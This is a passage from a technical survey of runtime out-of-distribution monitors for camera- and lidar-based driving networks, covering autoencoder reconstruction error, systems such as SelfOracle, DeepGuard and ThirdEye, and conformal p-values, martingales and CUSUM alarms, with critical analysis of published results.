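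An autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar content accurately. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and set the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. In their test, this method classified all 100 digits as familiar and all 100 letters as novel. But when they trained a new autoencoder without the digits 2, 3 and 5, 83% of the images of those digits were still classified as familiar, presumably because the strokes that make up a 0, 6 or 8 are enough to draw a 3.

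The network did better with a shorter code. Its middle layer originally had 50 neurons. A version with seven, one per known digit, and a different arrangement of the other layers missed 8% of the unknown digits and rejected 8% of the known ones. Rausch and colleagues chose this design after trying several on the same task, so the result is probably optimistic. A shorter code also makes normal frames harder to reconstruct. Seven numbers may be enough for seven digits, but a city street varies far more, and a code long enough to describe it may also describe much that the training data lacked.

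### The likelihood objection

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) adds a probability model. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and during training the network draws the number at random from that Gaussian before decoding it. The training objective adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

½ · Σ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²), summed over the code.

The penalty is zero when every m is 0 and every s is 1. It keeps the codes of the training frames in one compact region, where neighbouring codes decode to similar images. A monitor can use the reconstruction error, the penalty, or a suitably weighted sum of the two, which gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the frame. (The codes can also supply the scores for conformal tests, which belong with the methods for video streams.)

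Generative models often assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. This weakens the case for likelihood as a more principled score than pixel error, because likelihood should be low for anything the training data rarely contained. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained three types of generative model, including VAEs and normalizing flows, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. All three assigned *higher* likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same pair of datasets.

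Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to simple pixel statistics. The house-number pictures have roughly the same average as the photographs but vary less, so they fall inside the region to which the model assigns high likelihood. Reducing the contrast of a street frame has the same effect. In a simple model that treats every pixel as an independent Gaussian, halving each pixel's deviation from the mean raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.375 per pixel. For a grey image of 60 × 160 pixels, that adds 3,600, which makes the washed-out frame e³⁶⁰⁰ times as likely as the original under the model.

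An alarm for unusually high likelihood, like the one for unusually small Mahalanobis distances, detects this only if the likelihoods of normal frames fall in a narrow range. The likelihoods of street frames vary widely, and a foggy city street may have the same likelihood as a clear motorway.

### From a model car to SelfOracle

Richter and Roy applied reconstruction error to driving in 2017. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes their experiment. Richter and Roy trained a network to steer a model race car through a hallway without collisions, and trained a separate autoencoder on the same images. They classified an image as novel if its reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors. They cautioned that the hallway was highly structured and that pixel error would be less effective in more varied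 surroundings.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) established the method for driving. Its tool, SelfOracle, monitors networks that learn to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle by imitating a human driver. These networks output no bounding boxes or pixel labels, so the failures SelfOracle should predict are collisions and departures from the road.

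SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of normal frames. An engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that a normal frame would exceed with probability ε under the fitted distribution. In one of Stocco and Calzana's examples, the fitted shape is 15 and the rate is 392. This gives a mean error of 15/392 ≈ 0.038 and thresholds of 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

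They justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error is Gaussian, so that the sum of squares is approximately gamma. This cannot fully explain the fit, because a shape of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent squared errors of equal size, while an image has thousands of pixels. If the pixels' errors were independent, the average would vary by 2% or less between frames, but it varies by 26%. The errors must therefore rise and fall together, as they would if some views of the road were harder to reconstruct than others. The curve is best treated as a convenient fit. The VAE's actual false-alarm rate in normal conditions was 4.6% at ε = 5%, which is close, but only 0.2% at ε = 1%.

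Stocco and Calzana trained three steering networks and several autoencoders on sunny laps of three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. They then ran each network on each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition was the original sunshine. The other seven were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each of those three kinds of weather. Their intensity rose and fell over 60 seconds.

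An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for ε = 5% in the altered conditions.

| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% |
| Next-frame predictor (LSTM) | 0.915 | 10% |
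| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% |

The normal windows in this test also came from altered weather, so the VAE had to separate dangerous conditions from milder ones. Its AUROC of 0.924 is good for a monitor that uses no information from the steering network. However, only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure, and its false-alarm rate was more than twice the chosen 5%.

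The next-frame predictor ranked the windows almost as well as the VAE but caught only 10% of the failures. It raised no false alarms in normal conditions, which suggests that its fitted threshold was far too high. The choice of threshold therefore mattered more here than the choice of network. The baseline, DeepRoad, resembles the monitors that use a separate pretrained encoder. But it reduces the features to three numbers, and Stocco and Calzana had to reimplement it, so its poor result is weak evidence about the stronger encoders that Keser and colleagues tested.

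According to the paper's summary, SelfOracle predicts 77% of failures "up to 6 seconds in advance", but the 77% comes from the test with a gap of just over four seconds. When Stocco and Calzana varied the gap in a separate comparison, performance declined only slightly out to about six seconds. They warn that the small decline may be a product of the test, because the weather worsened gradually by design and signs of trouble were present long before each crash.

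### DeepGuard's graded responses

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, used the same simulator, steering networks and kind of gamma threshold as SelfOracle. Their VAE predicted 93%, 83% and 80% of failures for the three networks. They compare the 93% with SelfOracle's 77%, but the 93% is for their best network and the 77% is an average over all three. Pooled in the same way, DeepGuard's figure is 84%.

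Even that comparison is inexact. The paper's SelfOracle results match those published by Stocco and Calzana digit for digit, so Hussain and colleagues apparently copied them instead of running SelfOracle on their own recordings. Differences in the simulated drives could account for the remaining seven points.

DeepGuard adds a response that depends on the size of the reconstruction error. Once the error reaches 0.05, the system waits for the disturbance to pass or warns the driver. At 0.059 it also slows the car, and at 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands over control. Hussain and colleagues report that these measures prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted failures, depending on the network. They chose the highest limit after observing that most collisions occurred above it, so the limits reflect the failures in their own experiments. A different autoencoder or camera would need new limits.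 The results do not account for the harm that an unnecessary emergency stop could cause in traffic.

### Using the driving network's own signals

A separate autoencoder gives every part of the image equal weight, even those that have no influence on the driving. Chen and colleagues point out that the shape of a cloud or the colour of a shop sign should not affect the steering, but both affect the reconstruction error. They therefore filter each image through the steering network first. VisualBackProp combines the activation maps of the network's deep layers, which respond to relevant content, with the finer maps of its early layers into a mask. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these masks, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to the steering angle, instead of the images.

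They also replace the squared error with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 for a perfect copy. They added noise to one copy of an example image and brightened another, so that both had almost the same squared error. SSIM fell to 0.64 for the noisy copy but only to 0.98 for the brighter one. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because image networks tolerate brightness changes better than noise, but it is a drawback for a monitor that should detect changes in exposure.

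They trained the system on real road images from California and tested it on 500 held-out images and 500 from an indoor track for model cars. SSIM averaged about 0.7 on the road images and almost 0 on the indoor ones, and the system flagged every indoor image. This test was easy because a street and an indoor track look very different. A more informative test compared noisy road images with clean ones, which SSIM could separate but squared error could not, even after the masking.

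ThirdEye also monitors what the steering network responds to. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, compute an attention map for each frame, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. Such maps are noisy, so they average the maps of 20 copies of the frame with random noise added. This requires 20 backward passes per frame, a considerable load for a car's computer. They then reduce the map to one of three scores:

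- its average value;
- its average change since the previous frame;
- the error of a VAE trained to copy the attention maps from normal driving.

(As printed, the formula for the change adds up positive and negative differences, so attention that moved from the road to the sky without changing in total would score zero. The code may use absolute values, since the paper describes all the scores as positive.)

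Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on one steering network in the Udacity simulator. They ran the network in extreme and mild weather, and in sunshine they ran versions of it that they had deliberately damaged, for example by training on wrong labels. The tests contained 349 failures, two thirds of them caused by damaged networks. The table shows the share of failures each system predicted using its highest score in a one-second window, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

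| Score | Extreme weather | Mild weather | Damaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| ThirdEye, change | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| SelfOracle | 87% | 98% | 74% |

In bad weather, SelfOracle, which reconstructs the camera image, caught almost as many failures as ThirdEye, which reconstructs attention maps. The two differed clearly when the network itself was damaged and the camera image was normal. SelfOracle predicted 97% of these failures one second ahead but 54% three seconds ahead. In an example that Stocco and colleagues examined, its error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road and the view had changed. ThirdEye's advantage is therefore mostly in predicting failures without a shift in the input.

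The paper also claims a 142% improvement over SelfOracle in extreme weather on F3, a measure that combines precision with detection rate (the share of failures caught) and gives more weight to detection rate. This figure is doubtful because SelfOracle's listed precision of 23% and detection rate of 87% would give an F3 of about 68%, but the paper lists 33%. Averaging over conditions could explain some of the gap, but the paper lists the same 33% for a second version of SelfOracle with different precision and detection rates.

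Rausch and colleagues use the perception network more simply. They run their digit classifier on both the original image and the autoencoder's copy and raise an alarm if the two labels differ. This caught all the unknown digits and letters but also rejected 20% of the known digits. A driving monitor could similarly compare a segmenter's outputs on a frame and its copy, and would then ignore lost detail that didn't change the labels. But it would have to run the segmenter twice, and it would miss any error the segmenter repeated on the copy.

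### What the simulator leaves untested

The tests of SelfOracle, DeepGuard and ThirdEye all used closed tracks in the same simulator. In SelfOracle's normal runs, the cars drove the same tracks in the same weather as in training. The 4.6% false-alarm rate in those runs does not measure how often false alarms would occur on unfamiliar but ordinary streets, which a real car encounters every day. These tests omit frames like the busy street in the earlier example.

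The tracks also make the autoencoder's task unusually easy. According to Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle's VAE compresses each image into a code of just two numbers. Two numbers can be enough to describe a position on a familiar track, but the decoder can produce little from them except typical views of that track, so fog or snow produces a large error. A monitor for a real city would need a much longer code and might reconstruct fog with far less error.

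Another limitation is that the weather is rendered. Simulated rain consists of particles drawn over the scene at an adjustable rate, whereas real rain also leaves reflections on the road and drops on the lens. SelfOracle's results are broken down by steering network and not by weather, so readers can't tell whether fog was harder to detect than snow.

### Predicting the next frame

An autoencoder can copy the current frame only because it receives that frame as input. A predictive monitor receives the preceding frames and predicts the current one, and its score is the difference between the predicted and actual images. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) uses this method and defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. An aircraft appearing in the sky is unpredictable but harmless, so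 the monitor uses a segmenter to restrict the score to moving road users near the vehicle's path, such as pedestrians and cars.

Prediction error can reveal a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked trailer, a danger that single-frame monitors miss. It is less suited to detecting whole-frame shift. After the first few seconds of steady fog, the next frame is easy to predict because it will probably be foggy too, with little visible detail to move. Frames are harder to predict during a sharp turn on a clear day because the turn brings new scenery into view. Prediction error is therefore likely to be highest when fog or darkness begins suddenly, and a monitor would have to retain the alarm after the error fell.

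World models are larger generative networks that predict future frames from past frames and the car's planned movements. Including the planned movements should remove some of the false alarms caused by turns. But steady fog is still predictable, so a world model given several foggy frames as context may simply predict more fog, and its prediction error would stay low.

### Diffusion models and lidar

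A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use one as a monitor, an engineer adds noise to the incoming frame, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The premise is that a model trained on normal streets will replace the lost detail with the detail of a normal street. The amount of noise plays the same role as the length of an autoencoder's code. With very little noise, the model returns almost any frame unchanged, but with a lot, it replaces the leaves and windows of normal streets too, so normal frames also have large errors. Increasing noise hides fine detail before it hides broad areas of brightness, so the model may reconstruct a plain grey frame with little error. Removing the noise usually requires several passes through a large network, so running the method on every frame takes a lot of compute.

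Reconstruction also works for lidar. A scan can be unrolled into an image in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface in one direction. Squared error on this image depends heavily on edges. If the reconstruction moves the outline of a car at 10 metres by one pixel, and the wall behind it is at 60 metres, that pixel is wrong by 50 metres and adds 2,500 to the sum. An error of 1 metre everywhere adds only 1 per pixel. A street full of parked cars can therefore produce a larger error than a sensor whose distances are all slightly wrong. Fog should raise the error but can lower it, because it removes distant returns and leaves empty pixels, which are easy to reconstruct. Counting the missing returns may detect fog more reliably than the reconstruction error does.

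### SMIRK and the emergency brake

A reconstruction monitor can also form part of a formal safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. SMIRK runs in an industry-grade simulator and finds pedestrians with a YOLO detector. Stocco and colleagues describe its out-of-distribution monitor as a VAE paired with the detector.

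Borg and colleagues also publish a complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine-learning component is safe enough for its purpose. They follow the AMLAS method, which requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The argument starts with a careful specification and a deliberately small operational design domain. The monitor adds a further layer that should let the system fail safely when the detector receives input unlike its training data. A small design domain suits an autoencoder because the autoencoder has fewer kinds of normal scene to reconstruct.

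The right response to an alarm is less obvious for an emergency brake than for a car that can hand over to its driver. Blocking the brake after an alarm can prevent a dangerous stop for something the detector has mistaken for a pedestrian, but a false alarm can also stop the car from braking for a real one. If a single alarm rules out braking for that object from then on, the decision doesn't flicker between frames, but this risk increases. If each frame of a real pedestrian has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 26% of pedestrians within 30 frames, or three seconds at ten frames a second. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to coincide, so the true figure would be lower, but a false-alarm rate that looks small per frame can still be far too high for such a rule.

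Borg and colleagues also warn that simulator data are especially limited as negative examples, the scenes without a pedestrian from which the detector learns what to ignore. The monitor has a related problem, because an autoencoder trained on rendered frames learns what the simulator's images look like and so might treat every frame from a real camera as novel.

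## Turning scores into alarms over a video stream

A monitor that scores every frame from a camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 scores an hour. To turn them into alarms, it needs one rule for judging how unusual a single score is and another for how much evidence to collect from successive frames before interrupting the drive.

### The conformal p-value

SelfOracle fits a gamma curve to normal scores and reads its threshold from the curve. A *conformal p-value* needs no curve. Engineers set aside n normal frames that they did not use to fit the monitor, call them the calibration frames, and store their scores. For a new frame,

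p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new frame's score, p = 5/1000. A small p means the frame is unusual.

If the new frame is as normal as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a p-value of 5/1000 or less is 0.5%. In general, a normal frame has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A bad score causes missed shifts but does not change the false-alarm rate. The interval monitor that Hashemi and colleagues built for the PolyYolo detector ranks frames this way. It has 100 calibration images, so its p-values cannot fall below 1/101, however strange the frame is.

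The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 999 independent calibration frames and a limit of p = 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate for a single set typically lies between 0.7% and 1.3%.

The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the frames is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not for frames from a handful of drives. Suppose the 999 calibration frames come from ten drives, each with its own streets and weather. A new normal drive has a 1 in 11 chance of being the most unusual of the eleven. If all its frames then score higher than the calibration frames, each gets p = 0.001. Only one normal frame in a thousand should get a value that low, but every frame would in about 9% of normal drives.

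### Windows, martingales and cumulative sums

The simplest way to combine frames is a moving window. The monitor might raise an alarm when at least seven of the last ten frames have p ≤ 0.05. If the frames were independent, fewer than one in ten million normal windows would meet this condition.

A *test martingale* has no fixed window. It is a running total of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and it behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on every p-value before seeing it. One such bet multiplies the wealth by

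f(p) = 0.5 · p^(−0.5).

The average of f over all values of p between 0 and 1 is 1, so on normal frames the bet is fair. A frame with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, a frame with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a frame with p = 1 halves it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that evidence built from fair bets ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the run. For α = 0.01 the alarm limit is therefore 100, and three frames in a row at p = 0.01 multiply the evidence by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which passes it. Raising an alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would instead flag one normal frame in a hundred for as long as the stream runs.

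This bet grows only when p-values are small. When fog lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the foggy frames have p-values near 1, and each frame roughly halves the evidence.

Long normal drives also slow detection. The bet is fair on average because a few large gains balance many small losses, but the average of ln f on normal frames is −0.19. After 1,000 normal frames, or 100 seconds, the evidence has typically shrunk to e⁻¹⁹³. If every frame then has p = 0.01, the evidence takes another 123 frames to reach 100. After an hour of normal driving, it takes more than seven minutes.

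A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, removes this debt. It adds up the logarithms of the bets but never lets the total fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln f(p(t))).

The total is never negative when the shift begins, however long the car has driven normally, but in exchange the guarantee is weaker. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains that methods of this kind usually control the average time until a false alarm, and that a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. If frames are independent and the alarm is set at S = ln C, that average is at least C frames. With C = 100, the guaranteed minimum is only ten seconds. Raising C to 360,000 increases it to ten hours, but at p = 0.01 the alarm then takes eight frames instead of three, which is half a second longer.

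### Ten frames of one harmless scene

All these calculations assume that frames are independent, but consecutive video frames are often nearly identical. Suppose the car waits at a red light behind a lorry with an unusual paint scheme, a harmless but slightly rare scene with p = 0.05. One frame multiplies the evidence by 2.24. Ten near-identical frames multiply it by 3,125, more than thirty times the limit, and a minute of them would take it past 10²⁰⁹, although the frames after the first contain almost no new information.

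Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the bet is fair only if p is uniform given everything that came before. Once one frame of the lorry has p = 0.05, the next will also have p close to 0.05, so the result of a bet on small p-values is already known. A CUSUM has the same flaw, since it removes losses and keeps gains. The rule of seven frames in ten also fails, because its false-alarm probability rises from less than one in ten million to one in twenty if all ten frames are copies of one another.

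The most direct remedy is to drop frames. If scores stay correlated for about five seconds, the monitor can use one frame in fifty. Three frames at p = 0.01 are still enough for an alarm, but the third arrives 10 to 15 seconds after the shift begins, when a car at 100 km/h has already travelled 280 to 420 metres. Keeping one frame per hundred metres instead would deal with the red light. Neither method deals with a long tunnel or an hour of light drizzle, which can make every kept frame slightly unusual for the same reason.

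Engineers can also give a whole window one score, such as the average over five seconds, and rank it among the scores of calibration windows of the same length. Correlation between frames within a window doesn't invalidate this ranking, because the calibration windows have it too. However, the monitor must wait for shifted frames to fill most of a window, which delays the alarm by up to five seconds in this example. Neighbouring windows from the same tunnel are also still correlated, so multiplying their bets would cause the same problem as multiplying the bets from correlated frames, only more slowly.

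The most thorough remedy is to calibrate on whole drives. Engineers run the complete monitor, including CUSUM, over each of 99 normal drives, record the highest total in each, and set the alarm limit at the highest of these 99 peaks. If a new normal drive is exchangeable with the others, its peak exceeds the limit with probability at most 1/100, however correlated its frames are. The detection delay then depends on the most unusual calibration drive. If one of them included 100 consecutive tunnel frames at p = 0.05, the limit is at least 80 in logarithmic units, and a real shift with p = 0.01 takes just over 50 frames, or five seconds, to exceed it. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% per drive also requires about a hundred drives of similar length, and 0.1% requires about a thousand.

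### Detectors tested in simulated driving

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied p-values and martingales to an emergency braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller brakes accordingly. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and collected another 2,040 images under the same conditions for calibration. Using separate images for fitting and ranking is called *inductive conformal detection*, and it means the monitor never has to recompute the stored scores while driving.

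The method has two versions. The first uses a variational autoencoder to draw N codes for each frame and decode them into N copies. It computes a p-value from each copy's error and multiplies the N bets based on those p-values. A CUSUM then adds up the logarithm of this product over successive frames, subtracting a constant at each frame to keep the total low in normal driving. The second uses deep SVDD, which trains a network to map all normal frames close to one point. This version scores a frame by its distance from that point and multiplies the bets for the last N frames. Both versions average the bet over all exponents instead of fixing the exponent at −0.5.

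Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 short braking episodes. The rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 episodes and gradually rose above 20 in the other 92. Both versions detected all 92. For each N, the table shows the setting with the fewest false alarms, with the delay counted from when the rain passed 20.

| Version | N | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 0.99 s |
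| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0.93 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0.92 s |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 1.04 s |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0.66 s |

At the episodes' starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels 25 to 28 metres of the initial distance of about 100 metres in one second. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because rain at a setting of 21 hardly differs from rain at 20. The autoencoder version with N = 20 is also too slow for the task, because it took 75 milliseconds per frame on the test computer and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The deep SVDD version took about 2 milliseconds per frame.

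Cai and Koutsoukos obtained these false-alarm results by searching for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes, not by applying Ville's inequality. They acknowledge that video frames are correlated and that a martingale over the whole stream would grow even in normal driving, so they use a short window. They argue that frames within a short window differ only by noise and are therefore exchangeable. The frames may be exchangeable with each other, but the p-values also require them to be exchangeable with the calibration frames, and ten views of one street are not exchangeable with 2,040 images from many simulated runs.

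The autoencoder version has the same difficulty within a single frame. Its N copies all come from one image, so a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reproduces badly lowers all N p-values together. In a normal episode that Cai and Koutsoukos plotted, such a sign raised the autoencoder version's evidence more than the other version's.

The alarm thresholds show how much dependence between frames inflates the evidence. One deep SVDD setting with N = 20 raised an alarm when the logarithm of the evidence passed 16, a factor of 8.9 million if the logarithm is natural. The 108 normal episodes contain roughly 15,000 frames if they all lasted as long as the published example. If the frames were independent, a test on that many should produce a false alarm less than once in 500 repetitions, but the only run produced one. The normal episodes also total only about 13 minutes of driving, so no false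 alarms in 108 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 3% per seven-second episode.

A later detector, tested on the same simulated brake, replaces the trained score with a *memory bank* of 141 representative images selected from about 2,000 normal ones. It scores a new frame by its structural dissimilarity to the nearest image in the bank. It then ranks that score among those of 1,000 calibration frames to get a p-value, and combines the p-values in a sliding window by their harmonic mean, n / Σ(1/pᵢ).

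The harmonic mean handles repeated frames much better than multiplication does. Ten frames at p = 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.05, the same evidence as one frame. Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining independent p-values, would give the same ten frames a combined p-value of about 7 in a million. The harmonic mean's error bound for dependent p-values is approximate, and it still needs each p-value to be valid, so having few calibration drives is still a weakness.

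In CARLA, the memory-bank detector flagged all 74 drives with heavy rain and none of the 26 normal ones. With the same settings, it also flagged every drive into fog, snow or darkness. It detected snow later than the autoencoder did because it waits until its window is full. The bound on false alarms applies to each window, though, and a drive contains a new window at every frame. In a separate check on normal windows, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on average. Zero alarms in 26 normal drives is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 11% per drive.

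The same design did less well on lidar. The test vehicle was a small racing car whose steering network was trained in simulation, and on the real track, reflective walls made some laser returns vanish. The detector used 8 drives for its memories, 10 for calibration and 236 for testing, 55 of which ended in a crash. At its best setting, it warned of 75% of the crashes, about 14 time steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of around 18%. That setting allowed a false-alarm probability of only 0.05% per window of 20 scans. The rates are not directly comparable, because an alarm on a drive with strange reflections but no crash counts as false here, even though the input had shifted.

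CODiT, a 2023 detector from Kaur and colleagues, scores the window as a whole. It trains a variational autoencoder on normal windows to learn *temporal equivariance*, meaning that a change in the timing of a clip should change the network's output in a predictable way. The score is the error in that prediction. Such a score can respond to unusual motion even when each frame looks ordinary. CODiT ranks the score among calibration scores to get a p-value, then combines several p-values with Fisher's method, which is exact only when the p-values are independent.

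### One frame per episode

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) avoid correlated images by taking one random image from each *episode*, a complete run of a repeated task. In their main example, a camera-based neural network controls an aircraft as it taxis along a runway. They treat the run as the right unit because, they argue, several unusual images from one run might provide no more evidence of a shift than a single one.

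They also replace the fixed score with a classifier that learns during operation. For each new episode, the monitor pairs the new image with a random image from a held-back set of old ones, and a small network predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, however good it is. A correct prediction multiplies the evidence by 2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54, and the two factors average to 1. After each prediction, the monitor adds the new image to its training data and updates the network.

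They tested the method in a flight simulator. They trained the monitors on images from the morning and afternoon, then ran them on images from progressively later in the evening. The alarm limit was 100. For comparison, they ran conformal martingales that score an image by its distance to the nearest earlier image, measured either in pixels or in the features of a pretrained network.

| Monitor | Average episodes until alarm | Missed shifts in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without shift |
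|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal martingale, pretrained features | 37.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Conformal martingale, pixels | 161.18 | 34 | 2 |

All three kept their false alarms below the guaranteed 1%. Recency prediction came close to the shortest delay its bet allows, which is 13 episodes because 1.46 must be raised to at least the 13th power to exceed 100. Thirteen episodes take almost a week for a private car that makes two trips a day, but only the first few minutes of the morning for a fleet of 100 cars. Luo and colleagues say the method is not meant to trigger a safety response within an episode. It would not help a single car that drives into a fog bank, but it suits gradual changes such as a lens slowly clouding over. In a trial on a floating robot, they progressively covered the docking target with white strips, and the method raised an alarm at episode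 21, nine episodes before the robot failed.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several of these monitors at once to find the cause of a shift. One checks the camera images for a shift, and another checks the aircraft's estimated position and heading relative to the runway's centre line. A degrading sensor should change the images first, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path. The image monitor detected increasing noise after an average of 14.92 episodes, compared with 38.10 for a conformal martingale. The position monitor detected a new airport after 21.73 episodes, compared with 62.80 for the conformal martingale.

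Knowing the cause of the shift mattered because it determined which repair worked. Noise raised the mean squared error of the position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Retraining on all the data lowered it only to 0.549, while replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.175. At the new airport, retraining that favoured recent images reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, but replacing the sensor left it at 0.759.

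Hindy and colleagues also built a brightness monitor on the ResNet-50 layer whose activations changed most with image brightness. It raised the first alarm in 89% of trials with a brightness shift and never responded to noise or to the new airport. A monitor like this could cover the dimming that on-off patterns and length-normalized distances miss, but extra monitors add false alarms. Three monitors with a false-alarm limit of 1% each can together reach 3%. Keeping the total at 1% requires raising each monitor's evidence limit from 100 to 300, which lengthens the shortest possible delay from 13 episodes to 16.

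### Growing and fixed reference sets

The classical conformal martingale ranks each new frame among all earlier frames, including those from the current drive. This makes the p-values exactly independent when the data are exchangeable, but after a shift, the comparison set fills up with shifted frames. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this *test-time contamination*.

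*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits a frame's rank into a part from the T frames before the change and a part from the ℓ frames since. Suppose every shifted frame scores higher than all the normal ones. The rank of a new shifted frame then depends only on how it compares with the earlier shifted ones, and its p-value is uniform between 0 and about ℓ/(T + ℓ). With T = 1,000, a typical p-value is 0.045 after 100 shifted frames. After 1,000 it is 0.25, where the bet 0.5 · p^(−0.5) equals 1 and leaves the martingale unchanged.

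The extreme case is a shift that exists from the start, such as a car that leaves its garage in fog. If the comparison set contains only frames from that drive, they are all equally foggy and the evidence does not grow. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate this with simulated classification data. Even when some normal data came first, only a small fraction of their martingales detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. (They also show that these martingales do not generally separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, respond with a weighted martingale that adapts to mild covariate shift.)

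A fixed calibration set avoids this contamination but makes the p-values dependent, even when the frames are not. If the calibration scores happen to include few high values, every later frame benefits from the same gap and the evidence can grow without any shift. Shaer and colleagues correct for this with a tax on each bet. Let q be the share of calibration scores at or below the new one. The monitor bets an amount η that q will differ from ½ in a chosen direction, and the bet pays in proportion to

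η(q − ½) − |η|ε,

where ε is the possible error in q due to the finite calibration set. With 1,000 calibration frames and 95% confidence, a standard bound gives ε ≈ 0.04. With 20 frames it gives 0.30, so the monitor gains nothing on average unless the mean of q rises above 0.8 or falls below 0.2.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the dependence exactly and need no tax. With n calibration frames there are n + 1 possible ranks. If N(j) earlier frames from the stream had rank j, the next normal frame has rank j with probability

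(1 + N(j)) / (n + t),

where t is the number of the new frame. With 999 calibration frames, the first frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the top rank. If the first five frames all had that rank, the sixth has a chance of 6 in 1,005. The monitor compares each rank with this prediction and learns from past frames which direction to bet in. It can therefore also respond to a shift that lowers the scores.

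The comparison used small photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, with a classifier's uncertainty as the score. The table gives the number of corrupted images needed to detect the shift in 80% of 150 trials.

| Calibration images | Predictive ranks | Growing reference set | Fixed set with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

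The advantage is smaller with more calibration data. In nine tests on artificial numbers with 1,000 calibration values, predictive ranks needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the taxed bet. Both methods missed changes that spread scores out without shifting them up or down overall. Kuang and Xia catch these changes with a second martingale that bets on distance from the middle rank. They average it with the first, which preserves the false-alarm bound.

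Their method leaves some contamination because its prediction includes earlier ranks from the stream. If the shift begins at the first frame of the stream, the average signal at frame t is multiplied by (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of calibration frames. With 1,000 calibration frames, the signal halves after about 1,000 shifted frames.

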